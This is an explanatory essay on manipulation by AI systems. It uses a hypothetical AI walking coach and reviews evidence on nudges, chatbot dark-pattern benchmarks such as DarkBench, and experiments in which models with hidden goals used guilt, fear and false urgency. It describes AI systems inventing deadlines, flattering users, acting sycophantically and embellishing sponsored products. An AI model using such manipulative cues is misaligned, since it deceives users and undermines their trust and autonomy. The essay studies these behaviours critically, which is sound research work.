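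A system may have an incentive to manipulate and still not do it, because training may never produce the behaviour that would earn the reward. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive, such as when a model copies a guilt trip from a novel. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives in training to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn, and developers can change those incentives.

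Under their definition, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Researchers could test this by changing which messages work and seeing whether the system adapts. For example, they could give the coach some simulated users who walk only after guilt appeals and others who walk only after false deadlines. If the coach learns to send each group the message that works on it, it is behaving as if it had a plan. Occasional guilt appeals to everyone, whatever their effect, would more likely come from imitating its training text. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure intent or how much of it should count.

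Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They think manipulation probably requires covertness, so they have the same difficulty with open guilt trips as Susser and colleagues. Identifying harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to establish because people change anyway. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn would count as manipulative.

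While the AI Act was still under negotiation, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to interpret the word "purposefully". The final text covers techniques with either the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting behaviour, so intent matters less.

Rules about individual messages can leave out intent, because an invented deadline misleads the user just as much whether the model planned it or picked it up from old sales copy. Intent matters more when developers decide how to fix the problem. They may be able to filter out a stray phrase, but an AI coach that looks for whatever persuades each user will probably find a way around the filter, and the developers will need to change what they reward.

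### Five hard cases

The table applies the tests to cases on which honest people might disagree. "Yes" means the case counts as manipulation under that test. The answers for Article 5 hold if an AI system is responsible and nothing unusual makes serious harm likely.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Careless influence | Too little reflection | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
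| A countdown to the real end of a sale | No | No, unless it causes needless panic | Depends why the shop chose it | Only if the time is very short | No |
| Enrolling users in evening reminders by default | Only if they don't notice | Usually no | Usually yes | Partly | No |
| A frightening but accurate picture of what smoking does | No | No, if the fear fits the risk | Depends why officials chose it | Partly | No |
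| "Your friend waited half an hour for you", said truthfully to a user who broke a promise | No | No, because the guilt is deserved | Depends why the coach sends it | No | No |
| "You're a natural athlete", said to an average beginner who keeps walking because of it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these disagreements matter little in practice. Defaults can be powerful. In Carroll and colleagues' example of organ donation, the default has a large effect on how many people register. For evening reminders, the operator can tell users about the default when they join and let them switch it off in one step. The reminders would then no longer be hidden, and users would have a fair chance to think about whether they wanted them.

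People writing rules for a coach also don't have to decide whether an open guilt trip is manipulation, coercion or just a bad reason. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature people are complaining about and ask whether it is a problem. The rules can forbid false claims about hurt feelings and repeated requests after a clear refusal.

A rule against all appeals to guilt would go too far, as the example of the friend in the cold shows. The user broke a promise and the friend really did wait, which are good reasons to apologise and turn up next time. But a model could also have made up the friend, so whoever checks the coach's message needs the facts behind it to tell whether the guilt is deserved. The frightening picture needs a similar check, since fear of a real danger can still be out of proportion to it.

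A reader can't detect carelessness in a true countdown or an accurate weather forecast. The evidence is in the company's records of what it tested and why it kept the winning versions, such as Emma Sleep's "Urgency Tactics Summary". A ban on careless influence would be almost useless to someone checking messages one at a time, but Klenk's question is a good one to ask the people who decide what a model's training rewards.

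The exaggerated praise matters most because it counts as manipulation under all four philosophical tests but not under Article 5. People use a coach's praise to judge how they are doing, so exaggerating it can harm the user even if they are walking more and feel good about it. A beginner who believes they are a natural athlete may double the distance next week and get hurt. And if the coach says the same to everyone, users can't learn from its praise when they really have done well. "You walked on four evenings this week, up from two last week" is also encouraging, and the user can rely on it.

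## Beneficial nudges and healthy habits

A coach that never manipulates anyone still has plenty to say. It can remind the user of the plan, suggest a drier hour, or report truthfully that this week went better than last week. These messages are nudges, and whether a nudge is acceptable seems to depend on four conditions:

1. The goal is the user's own.
2. Everything the message says or implies is true.
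3. Refusing is easy.
4. The user would still accept the nudge after hearing how it works and why the coach uses it.

### Are all four conditions necessary?

One way to test a condition is to drop it, keep the other three, and see whether anything has gone wrong.

A coach that warns of ice on the pavement serves a goal the user never mentioned, but the goal still counts as the user's own because they would readily affirm it. The schoolchildren in Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria are a better counterexample. They never asked to eat more fruit, yet most people would let Carolyn put it at eye level, since adults are responsible for what children eat and the food has to go somewhere. So some nudges are acceptable without meeting the first condition. Neither reason applies to an adult's walking coach, because it can ask the user what they want. If it starts mentioning calories to someone who walks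 to clear their head, it is pursuing a goal that somebody else picked, even if every figure is right.

Some people set the kitchen clock five minutes fast so that they leave on time. The clock is wrong, but nobody has deceived them, because they set it themselves. The coach, however, might repeat a mistake from its training text and tell the user that a twenty-minute walk burns 500 calories. The user wants to walk, can easily ignore the message, and might well forgive an innocent mistake, but they may also have eaten a large dessert because they believed the figure. The truth condition therefore excludes errors that the other three conditions allow.

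Refusing doesn't always have to be easy. Someone might give a friend $50 and agree to lose it if they skip a walk this week, so that skipping hurts. That seems fine because the walker chose the penalty and can decline to repeat it next week. It would not be fine for the coach's operator to impose the same penalty without being asked.

The last condition matters when a message passes the first three. Suppose the operator discovers that people agree to more when they are tired, so the coach proposes longer walks only at eleven at night. The proposals are honest and fit the user's goal, and the user can decline them with one tap. Most users would still feel used if they found out about the timing. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of this condition from the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wanted nudges to be transparent enough that "everyone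 can unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so". A "Why am I seeing this?" link with a truthful answer would meet this condition without an explanation in every message.

### How well do nudges work?

Researchers often measure the effect of a nudge with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how much individuals vary. If it is 3,000 for daily step counts, a *d* of 0.45 means the nudged group walks an average of 1,350 more steps a day than the other group.

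*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies covering over two million people. According to The Conversation, some of those studies appeared to have used faked data, and some people called for a retraction. The corrected abstract, which the research blog Data Colada quotes, puts the average effect size at 0.43.

A bigger problem is publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes but not failures. Suppose many teams test a nudge that has no effect, each with 50 people in the nudged group and 50 in the control group. Each team's estimate of *d* has a standard error of about 0.2, so a positive result is statistically significant only if *d* is at least about 0.39. If journals publish only those results, the average published *d* will be about 0.47 instead of zero.

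*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data to correct for this bias. The method combines several statistical models, giving the most weight to those that best predict the data. Some models estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, and others check whether small, imprecise studies report the largest effects, which is a sign of publication bias. For studies that reported several estimates, the last column of the table uses only the most precise one.

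| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Health nudges of any kind | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Food nudges of any kind | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

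The title of that paper slightly overstates its results. For all nudges together, the data fit "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well, and with the most precise estimates they favour some effect by roughly three to one. But for assistance, the category that includes a walking coach's reminders, the data favour no average effect by about eight or nine to one.

However, an average can hide large differences between nudges. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also reanalysed the data and got an average of about zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) replies that both teams' own models imply such differences. The models assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91 percent of the reported effects are positive, a bell curve centred near zero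 implies that a great many nudges backfired and were never published. A lopsided curve would also fit, with most nudges having little effect, a few having a large effect and hardly any backfiring.

This is a fair criticism of the headlines. The article also estimates that nudges whose true effect is positive have an average effect of between 0.26 and 0.44, but this is less helpful than it sounds, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average. A designer who can't tell beforehand which nudges have positive effects should expect the average effect of all the nudges, and can benefit from the large differences between them only by testing.

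The same article traces the largest effect in the data, a *d* of 3.08, to a cafeteria that served larger portions on some days. Bigger portions clearly made people eat more, but the 3.08 is so high largely because *d* divides the difference by the variation in how much people ate. That variation was very small, since everyone who finished the main dish had eaten the same amount of it. Counting calories for the whole meal gives a *d* of about 0.80.

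### Government nudge units

Another way to avoid publication bias is to study a complete set of trials. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government. They compared these with published academic trials, measuring how many more people took up what the nudge promoted.

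In the academic trials, nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, a third more than without the nudge. In the nudge units' trials, the average was 1.4 points, or 8 percent more. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

An increase of 1.4 percentage points means 14 extra people for every thousand who receive a letter. That is a good return on a free change of wording, but the other 986 do what they would have done anyway. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, also found a small average effect across 269 earlier meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and skills training. It was 0.173 as published and 0.063 after correction, with a lot of unexplained variation.

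### Gym visits

Exercise is harder to encourage than filling in a form, because people have to keep doing it. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 four-week programmes at once on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists from fifteen universities designed the programmes in small teams, and all the teams measured weekly gym visits over the same period.

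Forty-five percent of the programmes raised visits significantly, by between 9 and 27 percent. The best one gave people 125 bonus points, worth nine cents, for returning after a missed workout, according to Penn Today. It added 0.40 visits a week, ZME Science reports. Nine cents is a small incentive, so part of the effect may come from the message that a missed session doesn't end the habit. The walking coach's guilt appeal also comes just after a lapse, but it sends the opposite message.

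Only 8 percent of the 54 programmes, about four, had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Even if none had a lasting effect, one or two would probably appear to have one by chance. Impartial judges also failed to predict which programmes would work best.

Collins, in *Megastudy scepticism*, doubts that the results apply much beyond similar gyms, since the members had already signed up to a programme for building habits. The large sample was also divided among 54 programmes, which left only about 1,100 people in each, and the best of the 54 results was probably partly due to luck.

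### Fading prompts

The HeartSteps trial tested a phone app that suggested activity to 44 adults over six weeks, at up to five times a day that they chose. At each of those times, the app randomly suggested a walk, suggested a break from sitting, or sent nothing. It also sent nothing if its sensors showed that the user was already walking, as *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* explains. Researchers compared the steps people took in the next half hour with and without a suggestion. This design, called a micro-randomised trial, can produce thousands of small comparisons from a few dozen people.

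Over the whole trial, a walking suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by an average of 59, or 24 percent. Suggestions to sit less had no detectable effect. At the start of the study, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the count, but the effect declined steeply over the following weeks.

Fifty-nine steps take a little over half a minute. Most suggestions presumably led to no walk and a few led to a proper one, so the average understates the effect of a successful prompt. The decline in the effect is more troubling. When honest reminders stop working, the operator may be tempted to try a false deadline or an appeal to guilt, which may work for a while because it is new.

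Prompts may be the wrong tool for the later weeks of building a habit. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emotion Beyond Bias* that changes to people's surroundings or information tend to lose their effect once withdrawn, at least for behaviour that needs continuing self-control. The effects of some emotionally and socially engaging activities seem to last longer, but the evidence comes from separate lines of research that nobody has compared directly. If they are right, a coach's best suggestion in week six may be to find someone to walk with.

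### Trials of AI coaches

Before modern language models, coaching chatbots followed fixed scripts. A review cited in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that they increased walking by an average of 735 steps a day across 19 trials. Another review, summarised in *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (2025), found small to moderate effects on exercise, diet and sleep that didn't last well.

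The Bloom trial tested whether a coach that can hold a conversation would do better. It randomly assigned 54 participants to either the full app with its coach, Beebo, or a version without the language model. The simpler version still had weekly plans, reminders and a lock-screen picture of a garden that grew as people exercised. Both groups wore activity trackers.

People walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day during the four weeks than in the three months before. The share who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31 to 74 percent with Beebo and from 41 to 71 percent without it. Jörke and colleagues found no sign that the language model added to the increase. Their estimate favoured the simpler app by 692 steps a day, while activity held up a little better from week to week with Beebo. The trial was too small to distinguish either difference from chance. Because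 everyone had some version of the app and was in a paid study, the trial can't show how much of the overall rise came from the app.

Beebo seems to have changed how people thought about exercise. Their belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 in the other group. The researchers ran no significance tests on the surveys. In interviews, some people with Beebo said they had become kinder to themselves about missed days, and one had started counting digging in the garden as exercise. Such changes might lead to more activity later, but four weeks is too short to tell.

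People with Beebo also spent 5.6 times as long in the app. An operator who judged the coach by time in the app would have considered it a success, but the step counts showed no gain. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related lesson from Bloom, warning developers not to assume that users always want advice or that more information gives better results.

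To study whether an AI coach's empathy matters, Li and colleagues built three WhatsApp coaches on GPT-4o that differed only in how empathetic they were. One had instructions not to be empathetic, one used the model's ordinary manner, and one looked for remarks such as "I could have done better" and answered them as a health professional might. Thirteen people used the coaches over six weeks, reported their steps, and rated their confidence, their trust in the coach and their intention to follow its advice.

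The participants struggled to tell the three versions apart and often rated the unempathetic coach as more engaging and useful. But the warmer versions were associated with a larger average increase in steps, and the warmest with a faster rise in people's intention to follow advice. A study of thirteen people is far too small to be conclusive. If the result holds up, warmth can influence users without their noticing, and the fourth condition is meant for such cases. Most users would probably be happy to hear "I try to sound kind because people find it easier to keep going", but the same kindness would also make bad advice more persuasive.

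Both trials used models from 2024. Today's models are much more capable, so these results may underrate a current coach, for good or ill.

### Does a nudge survive disclosure?

Bovens thought that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, a nudge could not be both honest and effective, and operators would have to give up effectiveness to meet the fourth condition.

Bruns and colleagues gathered 23 publications that compared a nudge with the same nudge plus a disclosure, such as a note saying that the researchers had preselected an option to encourage people to choose it. Disclosure didn't weaken the nudges, and people were slightly more likely to do what a disclosed nudge encouraged, with a standardised effect of 0.12. This increase is doubtful because it disappeared in some of the corrections for publication bias and in the studies that also had a group with no nudge. In several experiments,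 the disclosure also openly asked people to help the researchers, which is itself a reason to comply.

The finding that disclosure does no harm is better supported, but mostly for defaults, which account for 88 percent of the effects in the analysis. All but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory, usually with little at stake. The two field studies, both about food, found practically no difference. A default can still work after it is disclosed because changing it takes effort or because people take it as a recommendation. Neither reason applies to a message prompting someone to put on their shoes.

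The coach's messages can be tested by adding the reason for each one and checking whether it would still work. The coach can say "I'm reminding you because you asked me to at seven" without weakening the reminder. A false deadline no longer works if the coach says "I'm telling you that your plan resets at nine, which it doesn't, because you might go out if you believe it." The guilt appeal is almost as ineffective once the coach adds "I can't be let down, but you may walk if you think I can." Disclosure does little to weaken nudges that rely on facts or convenience, but it defeats those that rely on a false belief.

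### Boosting and self-nudging

Nudges change a person's situation, not their abilities. Boosting, an approach associated with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, teaches people a skill they can use without further help. A coaching app could teach the user to make if-then plans, such as "If it's raining at seven, I'll walk round the shopping centre instead." After a few weeks, the user could make these plans without the app.

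In self-nudging, people arrange their own surroundings to steer themselves, such as by leaving their walking shoes by the door, putting the television remote in a drawer, or writing tomorrow's reminder in their own words. A self-nudge meets the first and last conditions almost automatically, since the person being nudged chose the goal and knows how the nudge works.

Participants in both groups of the Bloom study most often credited their weekly plans, the notifications and the garden with keeping them active, rather than the chat. "If I don't schedule a date and time, it doesn't happen," one said. Jörke and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who answered reflective questions before setting their own weekly exercise plan took more steps than people who received an automatically personalised plan. A designer could apply this by having the coach ask what usually gets in the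 way on Wednesdays before it suggests anything.

Neither approach suits everyone. Learning a skill takes effort, and some people would much rather get a reminder. There isn't yet good evidence that boosts work better than nudges on average, and Kaiser and colleagues' small corrected effect covers both. Operators also have a reason to neglect boosts, because a user who has learned to keep walking without the coaching app has no need to renew the subscription. A company that reports only weekly active users will count that person as a lost user.

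### "Don't let me off", and then "stop"

Bloom participants wanted different amounts of pressure from its coach, Beebo, and no single level would have satisfied them all. One complained that Beebo accepted whatever they proposed and that "no trainer worth their fee would do that". Another felt it was talking them out of exercise by suggesting they do less. Others liked that it didn't push. One said that, unlike with other apps, "I didn't feel pressured", and another had felt overwhelmed by a human trainer.

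Suppose a user tells the coach on Sunday, "I'll make excuses. Keep at me until I go," and then types "stop" on Wednesday.

Sunday's instruction deserves some weight because the user gave it calmly and foresaw exactly this moment. A coach that gives in at the first excuse ignores what they asked for. But by Wednesday the user may know something they didn't know on Sunday. They may have a sore knee or bad news from home, and they are the one who would have to walk. The coach can't tell through a phone whether the user has a good reason or is making an excuse.

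The coach should follow the user's later instruction, because stopping by mistake does less harm and is easier to put right than continuing by mistake. If the coach stops when it should have continued, the user misses a walk and can ask it to be firmer the next day, whereas continuing wrongly means harassing someone who has told it to go away.

A good coach would have asked on Sunday what "keep at me" meant, which would have avoided most of this. The user might settle on one more message after "not tonight" and none after "stop". The coach can then push back once on Wednesday with the user's permission, provided the product records that permission and lets the user withdraw it at any time. The permission covers persistence and perhaps bluntness, but it doesn't apply to other people in the house or carry over to next year.

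### When someone else chooses the goal

An employer offers its staff the walking coach for free, with a target of 8,000 steps a day. Some already wanted to walk more and are glad of the help. Others install it because their manager asked twice. The coach sends both groups the same truthful reminder, but the reminder serves a goal that only the first group has.

Evidence on nudges supports taking this difference seriously. Bruns and colleagues describe a proposal by De Ridder and others that how easily people can be nudged depends on what they already wanted. If so, reminders will do least for the reluctant staff, and an employer determined to raise the average will have to press those staff harder.

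If an insurer takes $30 a month off the premium of customers who reach a walking target, a customer who never reaches it pays $360 a year more. The discount is an incentive rather than a nudge, and someone on a low wage can't easily refuse it. Even a customer who sincerely agrees to the target may be endorsing the discount rather than the walking. One could ask whether they would keep the target without the discount. Someone who says no can still knowingly accept the deal, as people accept jobs, but the coach shouldn't then talk as if they wanted to walk for its own sake.

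It would be fairer if the employer paid for the coach but the user chose the goal, or chose not to have one. The coach should also tell the user who is paying and what the payer will see, because people read encouraging messages differently when they know that the personnel department receives a weekly report.

### A lie that gets someone walking

If the invented deadline works, a user who generally wants to walk goes out because of the lie and comes home pleased. It is hard to point to anyone who is worse off.

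The benefit is likely to be small, though. If a false deadline doubled the average effect of a HeartSteps walking prompt, it would add another 59 steps. A user who discovers the lie has reason to doubt the coach about more important facts they rely on it for, such as whether the path is icy or whether chest pain on a hill is a reason to stop. Until then, the user will plan around a deadline that doesn't exist, perhaps cutting dinner short to walk before nine o'clock.

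A user might consent in advance by telling the coach, "Lie to me if that's what it takes." If the permission covers only deadlines, the user knows that any deadline may be fake, so the lie is much less effective. If it covers everything, the user can no longer rely on what the coach says about ice or chest pain. The fast kitchen clock avoids this problem because it is wrong only about the time, and by a known amount. A user who wants drama can have something similar, such as a fictional drill sergeant who barks that the enemy arrives at nine. The user knows the enemy is made up but may still enjoy trying to get home first.

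The condition that a nudge be truthful can have an exception when a false message is the only way to get someone out of a burning building, but getting someone off the sofa for an evening isn't urgent enough to justify one.

### Is the coach being paternalistic?

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Thaler and Sunstein defend a mild version, libertarian paternalism, the idea that institutions can influence people's behaviour while respecting their freedom of choice (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022, *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*). Critics object that whoever designs a nudge must decide what is good for other people, and may know less about that than those people do. People who get used to being steered may also stop practising their own judgement.

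Defenders of nudges usually reply that no arrangement of choices is neutral, that people can refuse, and that the people being nudged judge for themselves what counts as a benefit. Bruns and colleagues cite surveys in which solid majorities of Europeans and Americans supported nudges, with more support for open nudges than hidden ones. But majority support doesn't answer the objections of people in the minority, who are nudged too.

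A letter that changes the behaviour of 14 people in a thousand poses little threat to freedom, but it also provides less benefit to justify whatever intrusion there is. An average effect is also a poor guide to the influence of a message tailored to one person's worries by a system that has talked to them for months.

The walking coach can answer the charge of paternalism better than a government can, because its user picked the goal and can change it. But the coach can still become paternalistic by interpreting that goal too broadly. A user who asked for help with walking every evening could soon be getting advice about bedtime, then snacks, then how much wine they drink with dinner, all of it for their own good and supported by sound evidence. One Bloom participant welcomed a suggestion to add stretching. Offering that once is fine, but the coach oversteps when it acts as if the user has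 already agreed to the new aim.

Users' goals also change. Someone who wanted to take an evening walk in March may have switched to swimming by June, and an AI coach that still sends a reminder at seven is promoting a goal the user no longer has. The coach could ask every month or so whether the user still wants to walk, and stop the reminders if the user says no.

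## How often AI systems manipulate, and whether it works

Researchers measure how often AI systems try to manipulate people separately from whether it works. Propensity is how often a system uses manipulative cues, which are recognisable moves, such as false urgency or the coach's guilt appeal, that a rater can mark as present or absent. Efficacy is how much the system's messages change what people believe or do. A chatbot that scolds its users in every message but doesn't change their beliefs or behaviour has a high propensity and no efficacy.

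Anyone who wants to count manipulation first needs a list of what to count. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, compiled one for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation. They went through earlier lists of dark patterns in websites, games and other technology, kept the ones that could apply to chatbots, and ended up with 37 in five groups:

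- exploiting data and memory, such as promising to keep a secret that the company's staff can read
- misleading people, such as posing as a therapist
- prolonging use at the expense of autonomy, such as ending every answer with a teaser for the next
- faking a social or emotional connection, such as claiming to have watched and enjoyed a film
- pushing people to spend, such as sending blurred pictures that only paying users can open

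Some of the examples come from the researchers' own tests. When they asked Meta's assistant to promise to keep a secret, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul".

The list covers 37 possible patterns but doesn't show how often they occur. Joshi and colleagues say that nobody has yet seen a chatbot use some of them, such as making people pay to keep something they already have. The list also includes accidental factual errors, cute characters, and rewards for logging in every day, which some users enjoy. A walking coach with a streak counter and one wrong calorie figure would match two of the patterns.

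### DarkBench

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often language models produce dark patterns. They defined six categories of dark pattern and wrote a few prompts meant to provoke each one. Language models then wrote more prompts in the same style, which the researchers reviewed, for a total of 660. They sent each prompt once to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three of those models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also judged whether each of the 9,240 replies showed the pattern.

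| Category | What counts | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% | 52–94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% | 41–97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material, such as misinformation | 55% | 15–86% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting itself as a person or as having feelings | 35% | 1–76% |
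| Brand bias | Favouring its own maker's products | 29% | 1–64% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 1–32% |

The overall average was 48 percent. Rates ranged from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are outdated.

Some of the categories count behaviour that isn't necessarily manipulation. Harmful generation includes writing misinformation at the user's request, which may do harm but doesn't manipulate the user. Leaving out that category barely changes the average, which falls to 47 percent, but it lowers GPT-4's score from 49 to 45. The sneaking category can count a lack of skill as manipulation, because a weak model can change the meaning of a text by summarising it badly.

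None of DarkBench's six categories covers the walking coach's invented deadline, guilt appeal or claim about other users. Kran and colleagues based the categories mainly on the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, and they acknowledge that nagging and confirmshaming may appear in other products. They also couldn't test models with the private instructions that companies add to their products. The coach could therefore do well on DarkBench and still send all three messages.

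The prompts are a bigger problem for estimating how models behave in ordinary use. Nobody knows what share of real conversations contain requests like those in the test, so the 48 percent failure rate can't be converted into a rate for everyday conversations. If the share were one in 200, for example, a model that failed on 48 percent of such requests would misbehave in about one conversation in 400. The differences between models are more informative, since every model got the same prompts.

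The judges weren't entirely neutral either. On brand bias, the Gemini judge was more lenient towards Google's models than the other two judges were.

### A lower score on a different test

*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the test to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. The new categories include dodging difficult questions and taking advantage of what users say they don't know. Two others cover reasoning that misleads the reader, and apply only to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers tested nearly 40 models, the newest from 2025.

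The average rate was 28.2 percent in Chinese and 28.9 percent in English. In English, rates ranged from 11.7 percent for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning turned on to 43.6 percent for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Nearly every model again did poorly on user retention, where the rate averaged 75 percent in English.

The drop from 48 percent on DarkBench to 29 percent on DarkBench+ a year later doesn't necessarily mean that models improved. Llama 3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored 61 percent on DarkBench and 30 percent on the English version of DarkBench+. Its anthropomorphism score fell from 60 percent to zero. Because the model was the same, the prompts or the judges must account for most of the difference.

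Liu and colleagues also excluded refusals from their count, which tends to raise a model's score. If a model refuses 90 of 100 prompts and misbehaves on five of the other ten, its score is 5 percent with refusals included and 50 percent without them. Llama's score fell despite this change.

Rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare. The audit of companion apps found manipulation in 37 percent of replies to people saying goodbye, while DarkBench found dark patterns in 48 percent of replies to prompts designed to elicit them.

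### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both propensity and efficacy in conversations with real people. They recruited 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three subjects:

- **Public policy.** Participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and give up part of their bonus to a campaign group.
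- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then stake a small bonus on their choice.
- **Health.** They chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

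Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of learning. One group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. The second group's model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The third group turned over cards that argued for one side, without using an AI system.

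The researchers looked for eight cues, which they chose with outside experts:

1. appeals to guilt
2. appeals to fear that exaggerate a danger or make one up
3. false urgency or scarcity
4. false promises
5. pressure to conform
6. blaming or maligning an out-group
7. making people doubt the people and institutions around them
8. making people doubt their own perception or memory

This list fits the walking coach much better than DarkBench does, since it covers the false deadline, the guilt appeal and the pressure from other users.

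Another language model judged whether each reply contained a cue, but only in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent of those from the model given only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning others and appeals to guilt.

A rate of 8.8 percent per reply adds up over a conversation. Every participant had at least five exchanges, and if each reply independently had an 8.8 percent chance of containing a cue, the chance of seeing at least one in five replies would be:

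1 − 0.912⁵ ≈ 0.37

The true share is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in the same conversations. Still, a model instructed not to deceive people may have manipulated a fair number of them.

The reliability of these rates depends on the AI judge. On clear examples labelled by experts, the judge was correct about 95 percent of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time. On a small sample of hard cases, experts agreed only slightly with the judge and no better than chance with ordinary raters. The large gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is probably real, but neither figure is precise.

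### The goal makes a large difference

Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated policy conversations in which a second model played the participant. The first model used manipulative cues in 64.5 percent of replies when instructed to manipulate, 22.3 percent when given only the hidden goal, and 1.9 percent when asked only to help the simulated participant reach a decision. The simulated conversations produced more cues than the real ones, so these rates are more useful for comparing the three conditions than as estimates for real conversations.

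*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested AI shopping assistants that recommended books, some of them sponsored. When told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, the models used superlatives and emotional language for those books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. They also embellished the sponsored books more, claimed more often that they were popular, and added caveats to the alternatives. These differences almost disappeared when the models had sponsored books to show but no instruction to persuade.

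An operator who tells an AI walking coach to get the user out for a walk tonight may therefore get more manipulation than one who tells it to help the user decide whether to go. Nobody has tested this on a walking coach, but a test would be easy to run.

### Did the manipulation work?

The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows on switching include only people who initially opposed the position that the model or cards supported.

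| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up some of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
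| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both AI versions were much better than the cards at changing people's minds about funds and policies, but they had smaller effects on what people did. For the policy donations and both health behaviours, including asking to speak to a health adviser, the differences from the cards were small enough to be due to chance.

In the policy conversations, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but had no detectable effect on the outcomes. The researchers compared the two AI versions on four outcomes in each of the three domains and found a significant difference in only three of the twelve comparisons. All three favoured the version instructed to manipulate, and the lack of a significant difference in the other nine doesn't prove that the cues had no effect. For policy, the 95 percent confidence interval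 for the increase in the share of people who switched sides, calculated from the counts, runs from slightly below zero to about 10 percentage points.

Health is the main exception. Instructing the model to manipulate raised switching from 41 to 55 percent, the study's best evidence that manipulation can work. But the researchers didn't count cues in the health conversations, so they can't tell whether guilt and fear caused the increase. Participants also found the less manipulative version dull and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the other version. They found both repetitive. One possible reason is that the supplements didn't exist, so a model that wasn't allowed to invent anything soon ran out of things to say about them, while a model instructed to manipulate had more material.

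Participants' ratings would have been a poor way to detect manipulation. In the policy conversations, they rated the two AI versions 4.25 and 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness, and rated the manipulative one only slightly less balanced.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, they were more likely to take an action such as signing or paying, but less likely to become more confident in their original view. An operator who tests a coach only in the United States can't assume that it will have the same effect in India.

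### Cues and changes of mind

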